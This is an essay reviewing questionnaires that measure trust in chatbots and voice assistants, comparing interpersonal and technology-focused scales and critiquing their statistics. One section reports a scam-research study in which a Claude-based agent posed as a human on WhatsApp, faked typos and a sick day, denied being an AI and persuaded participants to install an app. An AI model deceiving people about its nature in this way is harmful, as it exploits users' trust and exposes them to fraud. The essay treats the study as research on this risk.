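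People's answers varied widely from item to item. On a scale from 1 to 7, "I feel guilty when asking too much of Alexa" averaged 1.90, and Seymour and Van Kleek accept that the item made little sense. "If Alexa were a person, I think we'd get on with each other" averaged 4.29, which they count in favour of adapting interpersonal items. But that item is about an imagined Alexa who is a person, so people can agree with it without treating the real Alexa as one.

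Relationship scores correlated with trust in Alexa at .58, so people who felt closer to Alexa also tended to find it more dependable. The trust items, such as "Alexa responds the same way under the same conditions at different times," came from a technology scale originally written for systems that help people make decisions. Because the study did not test an interpersonal trust scale, the correlation is not good evidence that trust in an assistant resembles trust in a person. Relationship scores also correlated at .50 with trust in Amazon, so both results may partly reflect a general liking for the company and its products.

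Seymour and Van Kleek concede that they don't know whether their items measure the same thing in people's relationships with devices as they do in relationships between people. They find some reassurance that the items measure one general construct in the relationship scale's alpha of .88, but Cortina showed that a high alpha does not prove this.

### A language model posing as a person

Gressel and colleagues used an interpersonal trust scale to measure trust in a language model, and they used the same items for a human partner. They were studying scams in which criminals befriend people online and later persuade them to invest in fraudulent schemes, and they wanted to know whether a model could do the befriending. The 22 people who completed the study chatted on WhatsApp with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. One partner was a university staff member with six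 hours' training, and the other was an agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers told participants that both partners were people. To keep up the pretence, the agent made typing errors, delayed its replies, took a sick day and denied being an AI. It claimed to be either Jairam, a software engineer from Mumbai, or Ananya, a social media consultant from Delhi. At the end of the week, participants answered three reliableness items and three emotional trust items from the Specific Interpersonal Trust Scale about each partner, with the partner's name filled in. One of the emotional trust items was "I could talk freely to [Partner] knowing they would want to listen".

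The model scored significantly higher than the human on emotional trust (*p* = .004), but its lead on reliableness was not significant (*p* = .076). On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the model, compared with 18% for the human. The model also scored higher on overall trust (*p* = .007), but that score is harder to interpret because it included items about feeling more positive and less lonely after the chats.

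Participants in this study answered the trust items before they learned that one partner was an AI. When they rated Jairam, they believed they were rating a man in Mumbai who had been kind to them all week. The items kept their usual meaning, except that they now referred to a recent online acquaintance instead of a close friend. Researchers transfer a scale from people to machines only when respondents know they are rating a machine, so the study is not evidence that interpersonal scales work for chatbots. It does show, in a small sample, that a model can gain the kind of trust people give each other by passing as a person.

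Some participants had doubts. One asked their partner whether he was using AI to answer and believed the denial. Gressel and colleagues report that nearly all the doubters decided they were talking to a human. Once told that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one, which the researchers attribute to hindsight. The survey revealed which partner was the AI before asking how convinced participants had been, so hindsight could have affected that answer too. If a few participants had guessed earlier, the trust scores would mix ratings of a person with ratings of a machine.

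The survey did not repeat the trust items after revealing that Jairam was an AI, though it did ask whether knowing this would have changed people's responses. A better test would tell half the participants from the start and leave everything else the same. Any difference between the two halves would come from what people believed about Jairam. It could mean that people trust a machine less or read the items differently, and telling these apart would require a measurement invariance test on far more than 22 people.

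## The case for scales written for technology

Supporters of technology scales argue that software such as a spreadsheet or an autopilot has functions and a failure rate, but no wishes about the person using it. They therefore think a trust questionnaire should cover whether the system works, has the features the user needs and behaves predictably, but not whether it is kind or honest.

In *Trust in Technology*, McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009) argued that people can trust technology. They were responding to Friedman, Kahn and Howe, who wrote in 2000 that "people trust people, not technology", because trust means accepting that the other party might bear us ill will, and a machine has no will. McKnight and colleagues replied that trust often has little to do with will. A patient choosing a brain surgeon mostly worries about skill, since nearly every surgeon wants the operation to go well.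 A pilot handing over the controls has to consider whether a co-pilot is willing to fly, but an autopilot only has to be capable. They also pointed out that people say they trust their email to deliver messages.

The surgeon example works because patients can take the surgeon's motives for granted, but chatbot users can't always assume good motives. A shopping assistant that knows every product perfectly may still recommend whichever one earns its owner the most. McKnight and colleagues could answer that this motive belongs to the shop, and that researchers should ask about the shop separately. The argument from everyday speech is weaker, since people also say that their satnav lied to them. A trust scale measures what users believe, so questions about intentions may still be useful even though a machine has none.

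Technology scales also connect chatbots to older research on automation. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of calibration, meaning how well people's trust matches what a machine can do, back to the 1980s. People may misuse a system they trust too much or abandon a useful one they trust too little. Reliability items suit this research because experimenters can set a machine's failure rate and see whether the ratings follow, but they have no comparable rate to set for benevolence. If a chatbot gets a third of its answers wrong and its users still call it extremely reliable, they trust it too much.

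But even automation research started partly from ideas about trust between people. Bonnie Muir, who did much of the early work, built on the predictability, dependability and faith that Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had studied in couples. One of her questions, reproduced in *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”*, is "To what extent can the system's behavior be predicted from moment to moment?"

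### The making of the Jian scale

In a 1998 report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues objected that existing questionnaires were based on theories of trust rather than on data. They also noted that nobody had checked whether trust in machines resembles trust in people. They ran three studies to address both problems, and a journal published the work in 2000.

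Jian and colleagues first asked seven graduate students of English or linguistics to describe what trust and distrust meant to them, then to judge whether each of 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri was related to trust. The researchers removed 60 words as irrelevant or ambiguous and added 38 from the students' descriptions. They report a final list of 96 words, although 138 minus 60 plus 38 is 116.

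In the second study, 120 people from the university rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Each person considered only one kind of trust: between people, in automated systems, or in general. Words rated as closer to trust were generally rated as further from distrust, with correlations of −.95 or −.96 between the average ratings. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites and that one scale can cover both. Later researchers, including Scharowski and colleagues, have tested this assumption on AI.

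The five words most related to trust included "trustworthy", "loyalty" and "reliability", whether the trust was between people, in machines or in general. "Honesty" was also in the top five for trust between people and trust in general, but not for trust in machines, where "familiarity" appeared instead.

Jian and colleagues then took the ten words most positively related to each kind of trust and the ten most negatively related. Because the lists overlapped, this left 30 words. This step probably shaped the scale more than any other. A word could be selected for its relation to trust between people alone, while words for what makes a machine useful tended to be dropped. "Competence", "predictability", "robustness" and "usefulness" were on the longer list but not among the final 30, which included "love", "friendship" and "honor". Asking which words are closest to "trust" tends to produce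 synonyms and virtues, which may not be what people look for in an autopilot.

In the third study, 30 people rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of words, again each considering one kind of trust. A cluster analysis, which groups the words people find most alike, produced 12 groups for trust in machines. Jian and colleagues wrote one item for each group.

| Item | Words in the group |
|---|---|
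| 1. The system is deceptive | lie, deception, falsity, phony, misleading, cheat, betray |
| 2. The system behaves in an underhanded manner | steal, sneaky |
| 3. I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs | suspicion, distrust, mistrust |
| 4. I am wary of the system | beware |
| 5. The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome | harm, cruel |
| 6. I am confident in the system | confidence, assurance |
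| 7. The system provides security | security |
| 8. The system has integrity | integrity, honor |
| 9. The system is dependable | loyalty, fidelity |
| 10. The system is reliable | reliability, trustworthy, honesty, promise, love, friendship |
| 11. I can trust the system | entrust |
| 12. I am familiar with the system | familiarity |

People answer each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"), and researchers usually reverse the scores on the first five before adding up the total. The table shows how much Jian and colleagues changed the words when they turned them into statements. They replaced "love" and "friendship" with an item about reliability, and "loyalty" with one about dependability. In other items they kept the language of human character, describing a machine as deceptive or as having integrity.

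### How similar the three kinds of trust looked

To compare the kinds of trust, Jian and colleagues correlated the order of the 30 words in the three sets of clusters. The correlation was .84 for general trust and trust in people, .88 for general trust and trust in machines, and .89 for trust in people and trust in machines. They concluded that people do not think of trust differently in different relationships, and that findings about trust between people may also apply to machines. The study that produced the best-known technology scale therefore supports the case for using scales made for people.

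The correlations are less impressive than they look. The word order they compare seems to come from the report's cluster diagrams, and all three diagrams put the 15 distrust words before the 15 trust words. That alone would produce an average correlation of .75, even if the order within each half were random. The order within each half is also partly arbitrary, because flipping a diagram's branches doesn't change the clusters. The results show that people separate trust words from distrust words in much the same way for people and machines, but they are much weaker evidence about finer differences.

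The participants were also rating words, with no particular machine in front of them. In *Towards the development of an Inter-Cultural Scale to Measure Trust in Automation*, Chien, Semnani-Azad and colleagues consider this a flaw because the scale covers automation only in the abstract.

### A rating of 46%

The HRI Scale Database, hosted by George Mason University, rates questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction. Experts check the paper that introduced each scale against 13 criteria. They credited the Jian scale's paper with meeting six (46%), including explaining where the words came from and listing the final items. They marked it down for not defining trust and for reporting no test of the finished scale's reliability or validity. The 1998 report has a section on reliability, but it shows only that the average similarity ratings settled after about ten people. The experts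 also couldn't tell whether anyone had tested the 12 statements, as opposed to the words behind them.

Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and suggested validating it by making a system perform worse and checking whether people's ratings and their reliance on the system both fell.

The scale ranks fifth of the database's seven trust scales, but some very popular questionnaires on other subjects score lower. NASA's workload questionnaire gets 38%, and the System Usability Scale gets 23%. Each rating covers one paper, so later validation by other researchers doesn't raise it. According to the database's guidance, a scale with an imperfect rating may still be worth using.

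One of the experts' comments would be more serious if it were right. They write that the clusters behind the items seem to match those for trust between people. If so, the most used scale of trust in automation would come from the wrong set of ratings. In the 1998 report, the items do match the diagram with the caption "human-human trust", but the captions of two diagrams are probably the wrong way round. According to the text, "suspicion" joined "distrust" and "mistrust" in the clusters for machines, which is true only of the diagram labelled as being about people. The correlations fit a swap too. The word order for trust in general correlates at .88 with the diagram labelled "human-human" and at .84 with the one labelled "human-machine", while the text gives these two figures the other way round. (The third correlation, .89 in the text, comes out at .84 from the diagrams whichever way one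 labels them, so the report may contain another mistake.)

Jian and colleagues therefore probably did use the ratings for machines. The language of human character came in earlier, when they chose the 30 words, and remained in the final scale. Four of the 12 items are at least partly about intentions or character: deception, underhandedness, suspicion of intent, and integrity. Only the items on dependability and reliability are plainly about whether the machine does its job, and no item is about competence or predictability, so the scale falls well short of what the argument for technology scales requires.

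There is some evidence that people treat the two kinds of item differently. Chien and colleagues gave 65 people a large pool of items about satellite navigation, including the Jian items. The items on deception, underhandedness and suspicion of intent formed a component separate from the items about performance. The sample was too small for a firm conclusion from so many items, but the result is a reason to be careful about adding all 12 Jian items into one score.

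### Three alternatives

Three other technology scales differ widely in how much they cover besides performance. Madsen and Gregor wrote theirs in 2000 for intelligent systems that help people make decisions. McKnight, Carter and colleagues (2011), in *Trust in a specific technology*, developed theirs from 2009 work whose items were about Oracle Developer, a set of database tools. Gulati, Sousa and Lamas (2019), in *Design, development and evaluation of a human-computer trust scale*, tested theirs in two studies, with 118 and 183 people. The examples below use the 2009 wording for McKnight's scale and the revised nine-item version of Gulati's.

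| Scale | Dimension | Example item |
|---|---|---|
| Madsen and Gregor | Perceived reliability | "The system analyzes problems consistently." |
| Madsen and Gregor | Perceived technical competence | "The system correctly uses the information I enter." |
| Madsen and Gregor | Perceived understandability | "It is easy to follow what the system does." |
| Madsen and Gregor | Faith | "When the system gives unusual advice I am confident that the advice is correct." |
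| Madsen and Gregor | Personal attachment | "I feel a sense of attachment to using the system." |
| McKnight and colleagues | Reliability | "Oracle Developer is not going to fail me." |
| McKnight and colleagues | Functionality | "Oracle Developer has the features required for my task." |
| McKnight and colleagues | Helpfulness | "Oracle Developer provides competent online guidance." |
| Gulati and colleagues | Competence | "[The system] performs its role in [its task] very well." |
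| Gulati and colleagues | Benevolence | "[The system] will act in my best interest." |
| Gulati and colleagues | Perceived risk | "It is risky to interact with [the system]." |
| Gulati and colleagues | Structural assurance | "I can trust [the system] because [technology] regulations are robust and safe." |

Madsen and Gregor's scale has 25 items, five for each dimension. They defined trust as how confident a user is in a decision aid's advice and how willing they are to act on it. That definition suits a chatbot that answers questions about medicines better than anything written for autopilots does. Seymour and Van Kleek reused one of the scale's reliability items, about the system responding the same way under the same conditions, with the name changed to Alexa.

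Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short guide to the scale, describes its emotional components as the strongest indicators of trust, although faith and personal attachment don't fit easily with the idea that trust in a machine is about whether it works. Some of the attachment items may measure liking rather than trust. A user can agree with "I like using the system for decision making" because the system is quick. Chien and colleagues report that Madsen and Gregor never ran a confirmatory factor analysis, so it isn't certain that the scale has five dimensions.

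McKnight and colleagues follow the argument for technology scales most strictly. They replaced ability with functionality, integrity with reliability and benevolence with helpfulness. Helpfulness now means that the software has an adequate help function, which has nothing to do with caring. In the 2009 study, the three sets of items had alphas between .94 and .97 among 148 students. Such high values are unsurprising when the reliability items include "a very reliable product", "extremely dependable" and "a highly consistent piece of software", which are nearly the same question. The 2011 scale also has 15 items about technology in general or safeguards such as vendor guarantees.

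This scale fits databases and spreadsheets well, but parts of it fit chatbots badly. Giving help is most of what a chatbot does, so helpfulness and functionality may be hard to tell apart, whereas Oracle Developer's help function was separate from the work it did. One of the 2009 reliability items was "Oracle Developer functions the same way each time I use it." A chatbot may word the same correct answer differently every time, so a user could disagree with this item without trusting the chatbot any less. The 2009 items also don't directly cover whether what the software tells the user is true, which matters much more for a chatbot than for a spreadsheet.

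Gulati and colleagues, by contrast, kept benevolence from the model of Mayer and colleagues. Beltrão and colleagues explain it in practical terms, as meaning that the system is designed to give users adequate support, but the phrase "will act in my best interest" can easily mean more than that. In the OECD's catalogue entry for the scale, *Human-Computer Trust Scale (HCTS)*, benevolence refers to the system's "(perceived) intentions".

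In the revised version, the trust score is the average of all nine items, with the two risk items reverse-scored. Of the other seven, three are about benevolence, two about law and regulation, and only two about whether the system is good at its job. A new law on chatbots could therefore raise a chatbot's trust score even if the chatbot stayed the same. Including risk in the score is also awkward for a scale based on Mayer and colleagues, who treated trust and perceived risk as separate.

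Beltrão and colleagues have tried to make the scale useful for calibration by working out which scores are too high or too low. They showed 711 people a video about facial recognition for police and 227 people a video about biometric payments. Participants filled in the scale and chose a phrase for their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". From these answers, they proposed that an average of 2.30 or less out of 5 indicates too little trust and 3.61 or more indicates too much.

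These limits are based on how people describe their own trust and don't account for how well the systems work, so a score of 3.8 would count as too much trust even if the system were excellent. Beltrão and colleagues accept that the limits are subjective and depend on context.

Moritz Körber's 2019 automation scale instead covers the developers' intentions. The HRI Scale Database's entry *Trust in Automation (TiA)* lists the scale's 19 items. Most are about the system or automation in general, but one is "The developers take my well-being seriously." A chatbot user can answer that without deciding whether software has intentions, although they may know very little about the developers.

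## The case for new scales made for AI and chatbots

Someone who asks ChatGPT a question and then a follow-up may judge both whether the answer was accurate and whether ChatGPT seemed attentive to what they meant. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* calls the first judgement instrumental trust and the second relational trust. Technology scales mostly measure instrumental trust and interpersonal scales mostly measure relational trust, so a researcher who uses only one type of scale may miss the other kind of trust.

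A misunderstanding can hurt a user's relationship with a chatbot even when the chatbot still does its task well, and a questionnaire about reliability alone wouldn't detect that. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) argues that scales for automation or simpler AI can't fully capture how people trust language models, which produce fluent but sometimes misleading text in a tone much like a person's.

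### Building the Human-AI Trust Scale

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* introduced the Human-AI Trust Scale, the most thorough attempt to cover both sides. The researchers started with 63 items from six sources: the Jian scale, a scale for explainable AI, a robot version of the scale by Gulati, Sousa and Lamas, a scale for service robots, a measure of general trust in people, and the emotional trust items from Johnson-George and Swap's scale for close relationships. They also interviewed 12 people about generative AI and ran two focus groups of four. Most of what people brought up matched an existing item, so the researchers added only nine, for a total of 72.

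Between November 2024 and April 2025, the researchers surveyed people in China and the United States. They ran an exploratory factor analysis on the first survey, which 1,546 people answered, about half from each country. The statistics supported either four or five factors, and they chose four, partly because four were easier to interpret. They removed items that loaded weakly or on more than one factor, which left 54, and then cut items that repeated each other until they had 22. A separate sample of 1,426 people answered the shorter version.

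| Factor | Number of items | Example items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective trust | 6 | "AI is my close friend"; "I like using AI for chatting to relax" | .94 |
| Competence trust | 6 | "The AI is reliable"; "I think that AI performs its role very well" | .86 |
| Benevolence and integrity | 5 | "I could talk freely to AI and know that AI would want to listen" | .81 |
| Perceived risk | 5 | "The AI is deceptive"; "It is risky to interact with AI" | .89 |

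In the second sample, the four-factor model had a CFI of .956, an SRMR of .045 and an RMSEA of .055, so it met all three of Hu and Bentler's cutoffs.

The benevolence and integrity factor is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports that it explains 59% of the variation in its items on average, but the published loadings give 46%, below the usual minimum of 50%. The reported figures seem to be running averages down the table, so 59% is the average for all 22 items. The same error probably affected the factor's omega, a measure of reliability, which the paper reports as .97. The loadings give .81, the same as alpha. The factor still narrowly passes the usual test of discriminant validity (.68 against .66).

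This is also the factor with the most items from an interpersonal scale. Four of its five items appear to come from Johnson-George and Swap, and three of them still call the AI "he/she". One is about whether the user could confide in the AI without it discussing their concerns with others. Another is about whether it would avoid criticising the user in front of other people, a situation a chatbot is rarely in. This item has the lowest loading of the five (.58).

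### Other new scales

When Nordheim, Følstad and Bjørkli (2019) wrote *An Initial Model of Trust in Chatbots for Customer Service*, they knew of no questionnaire for trust in chatbots, so they adapted items from other research. They recruited 154 people who had just finished talking to one of four Norwegian customer-service chatbots, so everyone rated a conversation they had really needed. They measured trust and seven factors that might explain it: expertise, predictability, human-likeness, ease of use, risk, reputation and a general tendency to trust technology. Most of these factors came from a model of trust in websites. They also included an open question to find causes they had not thought of. Their final model kept expertise, risk and the tendency to trust technology, left out human-likeness, and added the chatbot's responsiveness and the company's brand.

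Choung and colleagues' 2023 scale comes from research on technology adoption, where they added trust to the Technology Acceptance Model. The scale measures both functionality trust and human-like trust, which is the belief that AI means well and behaves properly. People can have human-like trust in AI without feeling close to it.

Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, developed a semantic differential scale, in which people place a system somewhere between two opposite adjectives, such as "incompetent" and "competent", instead of responding to statements. The researchers collected 56 adjectives from older work on trust and reduced them to 33 pairs. They then wrote 32 versions of a scenario about an assistant, half of them about a human, and analysed answers from 151 people who had each rated two. They removed six pairs that did not belong clearly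 to one factor, leaving 18 for cognitive trust and nine for affective trust. The same two factors appeared when they analysed only the AI scenarios. The format should suit comparisons between people and machines, since "careless" and "careful" can describe either.

*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* presents a scale for people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. Twenty experts reviewed the items, and 1,343 users in seven countries answered them in November 2025. The final version has 36 items measuring trust, privacy, personalisation, perceived bias, perceived benefits, use and "humanlikeness". The researchers had planned to measure the chatbot's human-like qualities and two kinds of empathy separately, but the items for all three formed a single factor. Only four items measure trust, including "The chatbot provides credible information" and "Overall, I trust the chatbot", and together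 they have an alpha of .86.

De Duro and colleagues wrote a shorter scale for language models, based on Daniel McAllister's distinction between emotional and reasoned trust among co-workers. Before giving their eight items to 1,000 Americans, they had GPT-4 answer them 800 times to look for faulty ones. They analysed the scale's structure using responses from the 521 people who had used a language model, and kept six items in two factors, which they called closeness and reliance. The fit was excellent (CFI .995, RMSEA .046). The reliance factor measures a self-reported attitude, not behaviour.

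Some newer scales have a narrower subject or population. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) covers trust in health advice. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* presents a Chinese scale with three parts, which its developers examined in one sample of 455 people and tested in another of 479. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues (2025) are unusually clear that their questionnaire gives language models an overall score for perceived trustworthiness rather than measuring trust.

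### Whether users separate the tool from the partner

The case for covering both kinds of trust is strongest if many people trust a chatbot as a tool but not as a partner, or the reverse. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* sorted the people in its second sample into six groups by their pattern of answers. One group, 6% of the sample, considered AI competent but felt no closeness to it. Another group, 7%, rated AI middling on competence and low on closeness. The remaining 87% were in groups that rated the two at broadly similar levels, whether high, middling or low. No group felt close to AI while doubting its competence.

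Other studies found a closer connection. Cognitive and affective trust correlated at .78 in the first study by Shang and colleagues, and the two factors in the eight-item version of De Duro and colleagues' scale correlated at .77. Some of their statistics suggested a single factor, but De Duro and colleagues chose two, partly because the theory distinguishes them.

Shang and colleagues also tried changing only the emotional side. They asked ChatGPT to write replies from two chatbots to someone who felt lonely, one caring and one not, and showed both conversations to 44 people. On seven-point scales, the caring version scored 0.95 points higher for affective trust and 0.80 higher for cognitive trust. Warmth changed the ratings of competence almost as much as the ratings of warmth, perhaps because the caring replies were better advice for a lonely person, or because people think better of a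 chatbot they like.

In a second experiment with 168 people, the researchers varied both the chatbot's warmth and its competence. Warmth made a clear difference to overall trust when the chatbot seemed incompetent but very little when it seemed competent. If this holds up, a technology scale may be enough for a chatbot that does its job well. The relational items would matter most for a chatbot that is warm but does its job badly, where misplaced trust is also most dangerous.

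Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, give more reason to doubt that everyone needs the relational half. In their survey of 115 University of Edinburgh students, overall trust correlated at .55 with ChatGPT's perceived expertise but at only .14 with its human-likeness, and the latter correlation was not statistically significant. One student said that any attempt to be human-like made her distrust ChatGPT because she felt she was being tricked.

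But two-thirds of these students studied computer science, and their most common uses were coding and summarising. Among the emotional-support users in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, the estimated correlation between trust and humanlikeness was .75. The studies used different items and methods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. A trust scale probably needs relational items when people use a chatbot for company or support, but may not need such items when people use it to fix code.

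### Old questions in new scales

At least half of the 22 items in the Human-AI Trust Scale are recognisable from older questionnaires, so critics can fairly question how new these scales are. Five are Jian items with "the system" replaced by "the AI", at least two match Gulati's scale, and four appear to come from Johnson-George and Swap. Reusing items also keeps any faults they had. For example, "I am suspicious of the AI's intent, action, or outputs" still covers three things at once, and a user might be suspicious of only one.

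Shang and colleagues also drew their adjectives from older models, including those by Madsen and Gregor and by Komiak and Benbasat. Even in the emotional-support instrument, three of the four trust items come from two questionnaires published in 2024.

Developers can reply that reusing items is sensible because it connects a new study to earlier ones, and that they have at least tested the whole collection on people who were thinking about AI. The interviews for the Human-AI Trust Scale support this reply, because they turned up little that the older scales, taken together, had missed. But this finding also weakens the original argument for new scales. It suggests combining the older scales, because no single one covers everything, rather than writing many new questions for chatbots.

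New items can also introduce new problems. One of De Duro and colleagues' items is "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". It expresses trust in the first half and caution in the second, so agreement is hard to interpret. De Duro and colleagues noticed an odd pattern in the answers and suspected that people had responded only to the opening. They dropped two other items but kept this one, which loaded at .76 on one of the two factors.

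### Closeness or trust

The more serious objection is that "AI is my close friend" may not measure trust at all. In the exploratory analysis for *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, this item and "I feel that the AI is a part of me" had the highest loadings on affective trust (.97 each), so they strongly influence what the factor means. Lee and See's definition of trust requires an uncertain outcome and some vulnerability, but neither item refers to anything that could go wrong. People are often fond of friends they would never lend money to, and the man who told a chatbot about his drinking might likewise call it a close friend without believing what it says about his liver.

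The origin of the items adds to the suspicion. The researchers took only three items from the service-robot scale, all from a part called "Technology Attachment". They put "My needs and desires are very important to AI" under affective trust, although Mayer and colleagues would have classed it as benevolence. The affective trust items therefore seem to mix closeness, enjoyment and at least one belief about the AI's goodwill.

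The scale's correlations with other measures don't settle whether it measures trust or attachment. People with higher total scores used generative AI more often (.44) and described themselves as more addicted to it (.38). The researchers present both results as evidence of validity, but one would expect the same from a scale of attachment. But lonelier people scored lower (−.31), which doesn't fit the idea that high scores come mainly from people using AI as a substitute for friends. All of these correlations are for the whole scale, so we can learn little from them about the six affective items.

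Defenders of affective trust can answer that trust between people has an emotional side too. McAllister described it even among co-workers, as a bond based on genuine care. The second experiment by Shang and colleagues offers some support, since affective scores helped predict how much people said they trusted a chatbot even after the researchers controlled for cognitive trust.

That result comes from a different kind of item, though. Shang and colleagues asked about the chatbot's manner, that is, whether it was caring, patient or cordial. They had also removed "malicious–benevolent" and "harmful–well-intentioned" because each pair loaded on both factors, so their affective scale is closer to warmth than to goodwill. A better test of the item "AI is my close friend" would be whether people who agree with it take more risks with a chatbot, such as telling it a secret or following its advice,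 than people who consider the chatbot equally competent but don't feel close to it.

In the emotional-support instrument, the item "The chatbot feels more like a companion than a tool" counts towards humanlikeness, which *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* treats as a possible cause of trust. Keeping this item out of the trust score lets researchers test whether closeness leads to trust. If the score included closeness, the two would be related whatever users think.

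### The cost of another scale

These choices make results hard to compare. Suppose a company gives its chatbot a warmer personality and users start to think of it as a companion. Affective trust on the Human-AI Trust Scale would go up almost by definition, while on the emotional-support instrument humanlikeness would go up and trust might not. The two also classify confiding differently. The Human-AI Trust Scale counts the belief that an AI would keep a confidence as benevolence and integrity, whereas the emotional-support instrument counts "I feel safe sharing my emotions with the chatbot" as privacy. On that instrument, the estimated correlation between privacy and trust is .82, just under the .85 limit its developers set for treating two factors as distinct.

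The number of scales keeps growing because researchers often find that none of the existing ones quite suits their chatbot. In *Evaluating User Trust and the Factors Affecting User Trust*, Perez Eguiluz (2024) wanted to evaluate FarmBuddy, a chatbot that answers questions about farming and forestry. He knew of no questionnaire for chatbots that provide information, so he developed one with 11 parts, including appearance, brand and likeability. He hoped other researchers would use it.

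There is a good argument for some of this specialisation. A scale for health advice specifies what users are trusting the AI to do, as Mayer and colleagues wanted. The Human-AI Trust Scale refers to "AI" in general, so someone who uses one chatbot for work and another for company has to decide which to rate. Researchers could add a few specific items to an established scale and still have at least one score that others can compare. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) also starts from an established scale, validating it and its short form for AI.

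New scales also need testing by people who didn't write them, because developers choose the items, the samples and the number of factors, and have an interest in a good result. Outside researchers tested Choung and colleagues' scale in a 2026 study of persuasion by language models, and others have reused Nordheim and colleagues' items. The evidence above for the Human-AI Trust Scale, Shang and colleagues' adjectives and the emotional-support instrument comes from their developers.

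Two of those developers' tests also look less independent than they should be. The confirmatory half of the sample in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* was supposed to contain 672 people, but the reported RMSEA of .048 matches the full sample of 1,343. With 672 people, the same χ² would give an RMSEA of .068, which is above Hu and Bentler's cutoff.

Shang and colleagues report their confirmatory analysis as part of the study of 44 people, who gave 88 sets of ratings. But the degrees of freedom match a model with all 33 original pairs, not the final 27, and the RMSEA implies about 300 sets of ratings, close to the 302 in the exploratory study. Both teams therefore probably confirmed their factors partly or wholly on the same answers they had used to find them.

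## Whether questions about motives make sense for a machine

*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an assistant that analyses Reddit posts, includes the benevolence item "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind." Supporters of interpersonal scales want items like this one, which supporters of technology scales would rather leave out. Several purpose-built scales include them. The dispute is partly about what users mean when they agree with such a statement.

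A user who agrees with a statement about an assistant's motives may be thinking of the assistant itself. She needn't believe that it has feelings, only that its makers built it to help her and that it behaves accordingly. She may instead be thinking of the company that runs it, or she may like the product and agree with any positive statement about it. Researchers would expect different data in each case.

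| Reading | What the user is rating | What should change the rating | Expected pattern across items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | What the chatbot wants, or how it treats users | The chatbot's behaviour in conversation | Motive items separate from competence items, and people who think software has no motives call them inapplicable |
| Company | The intentions of the people behind the chatbot | A different maker, or news about the maker | Motive ratings follow opinions of the company more closely than competence ratings do |
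| General liking | An overall impression of the product | Anything that makes the product more pleasant | One factor accounts for nearly all the items |

A single answer can mix these readings. Factor analysis can provide evidence that answers reflect more than general liking, but it can't easily show whether users had the chatbot or the company in mind. A user who always thinks of the company answers just as consistently as one who always thinks of the chatbot.

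### Facebook as a website and as a company

Lankton and McKnight (2008), in *Do People Trust Facebook as a Technology or as a "Person"?*, held that technology can't consciously care about anyone. They still gave students items about competence, integrity and benevolence, because users may see a website in human terms even if researchers don't. They also included items about the technical counterparts of these traits: functionality, reliability and helpfulness.

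Of the 427 students who answered, 362 had used Facebook and rated it. Lankton and McKnight compared seven factor structures, and the one that kept all six qualities separate fitted best. It fitted better than a single factor, the structure expected if the ratings reflected only a general liking for Facebook. It also fitted better than three factors that paired each human quality with its technical counterpart, so the students weren't just treating "benevolence" as another word for "helpfulness".

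Facebook was the name of a company as well as a website. Lankton and McKnight give "Facebook is honest with me about privacy issues" as an example of a belief, and a student who agreed with it could easily have had the company in mind. The six factors are evidence against the reading that answers reflected general liking, but they don't rule out the other two readings. Confusion between product and company may be milder for a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which doesn't share its maker's name.

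Lankton, McKnight and Tripp (2015), in *Technology, Humanness, and Trust*, asked when researchers should use human-like trust items and when they should use system-like ones. They compared two technologies, one of which seemed more human, and measured how strongly each kind of trust affected user outcomes. The effects were stronger when the items matched the technology, with human-like items for the more human one and system-like items for the other. A second study confirmed that the two technologies differed in social presence, roughly the sense of being with somebody, and in the social possibilities they offered.

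On this evidence, researchers should use the human-like items for a chatbot that talks like a person. However, an item can predict an outcome well without measuring what the researcher thinks it measures. Someone who is fond of a product may say both that it cares about them and that they plan to keep using it, and the two answers will correlate even if the first isn't about motives.

The technologies compared are also a poor guide to chatbots. An earlier version of the comparison, Tripp, McKnight and Lankton's *Degrees of Humanness in Technology*, classed Facebook as high in humanness, a recommendation agent as medium and the database program Microsoft Access as low. But Facebook didn't give advice or hold conversations, and much of its humanness probably came from the other people on it. When students in a later survey rated an AI chatbot, human-like trust better predicted their willingness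 to depend on it, while system-like trust better predicted whether they intended to use it and found it useful.

### Voice assistants and their makers

*Human, hybrid, or machine?* (Weidmüller, 2022) compared a human model of trustworthiness, a machine model and a hybrid of the two for voice assistants. In two surveys at a German university in late 2018, first students and then employees watched recordings of Alexa or Google Assistant answering four personal questions, such as "How are you?", and three about the news. The human model fitted best overall, though the hybrid became acceptable as people's experience with assistants increased.

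This is good evidence that people's answers to interpersonal items about an assistant form the expected groups, but it doesn't show whose benevolence they were rating. In a later analysis of both surveys, with 1,288 people in total, the strongest predictors of the assistant's benevolence rating were how likeable participants found Amazon or Google and where they placed the assistant on a scale from "thing" (1) to "person" (101). People therefore seem to have drawn on both the company and the software. Few went far towards "person" on the scale. The average was 17, and almost a third chose 1.

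How credible people found the news also predicted how they rated the assistant on all three qualities, including benevolence. This could reflect general liking, but it is also reasonable to think better of an assistant that gives credible news. Because participants answered all the questions in one sitting, the analysis can't show which opinion came first.

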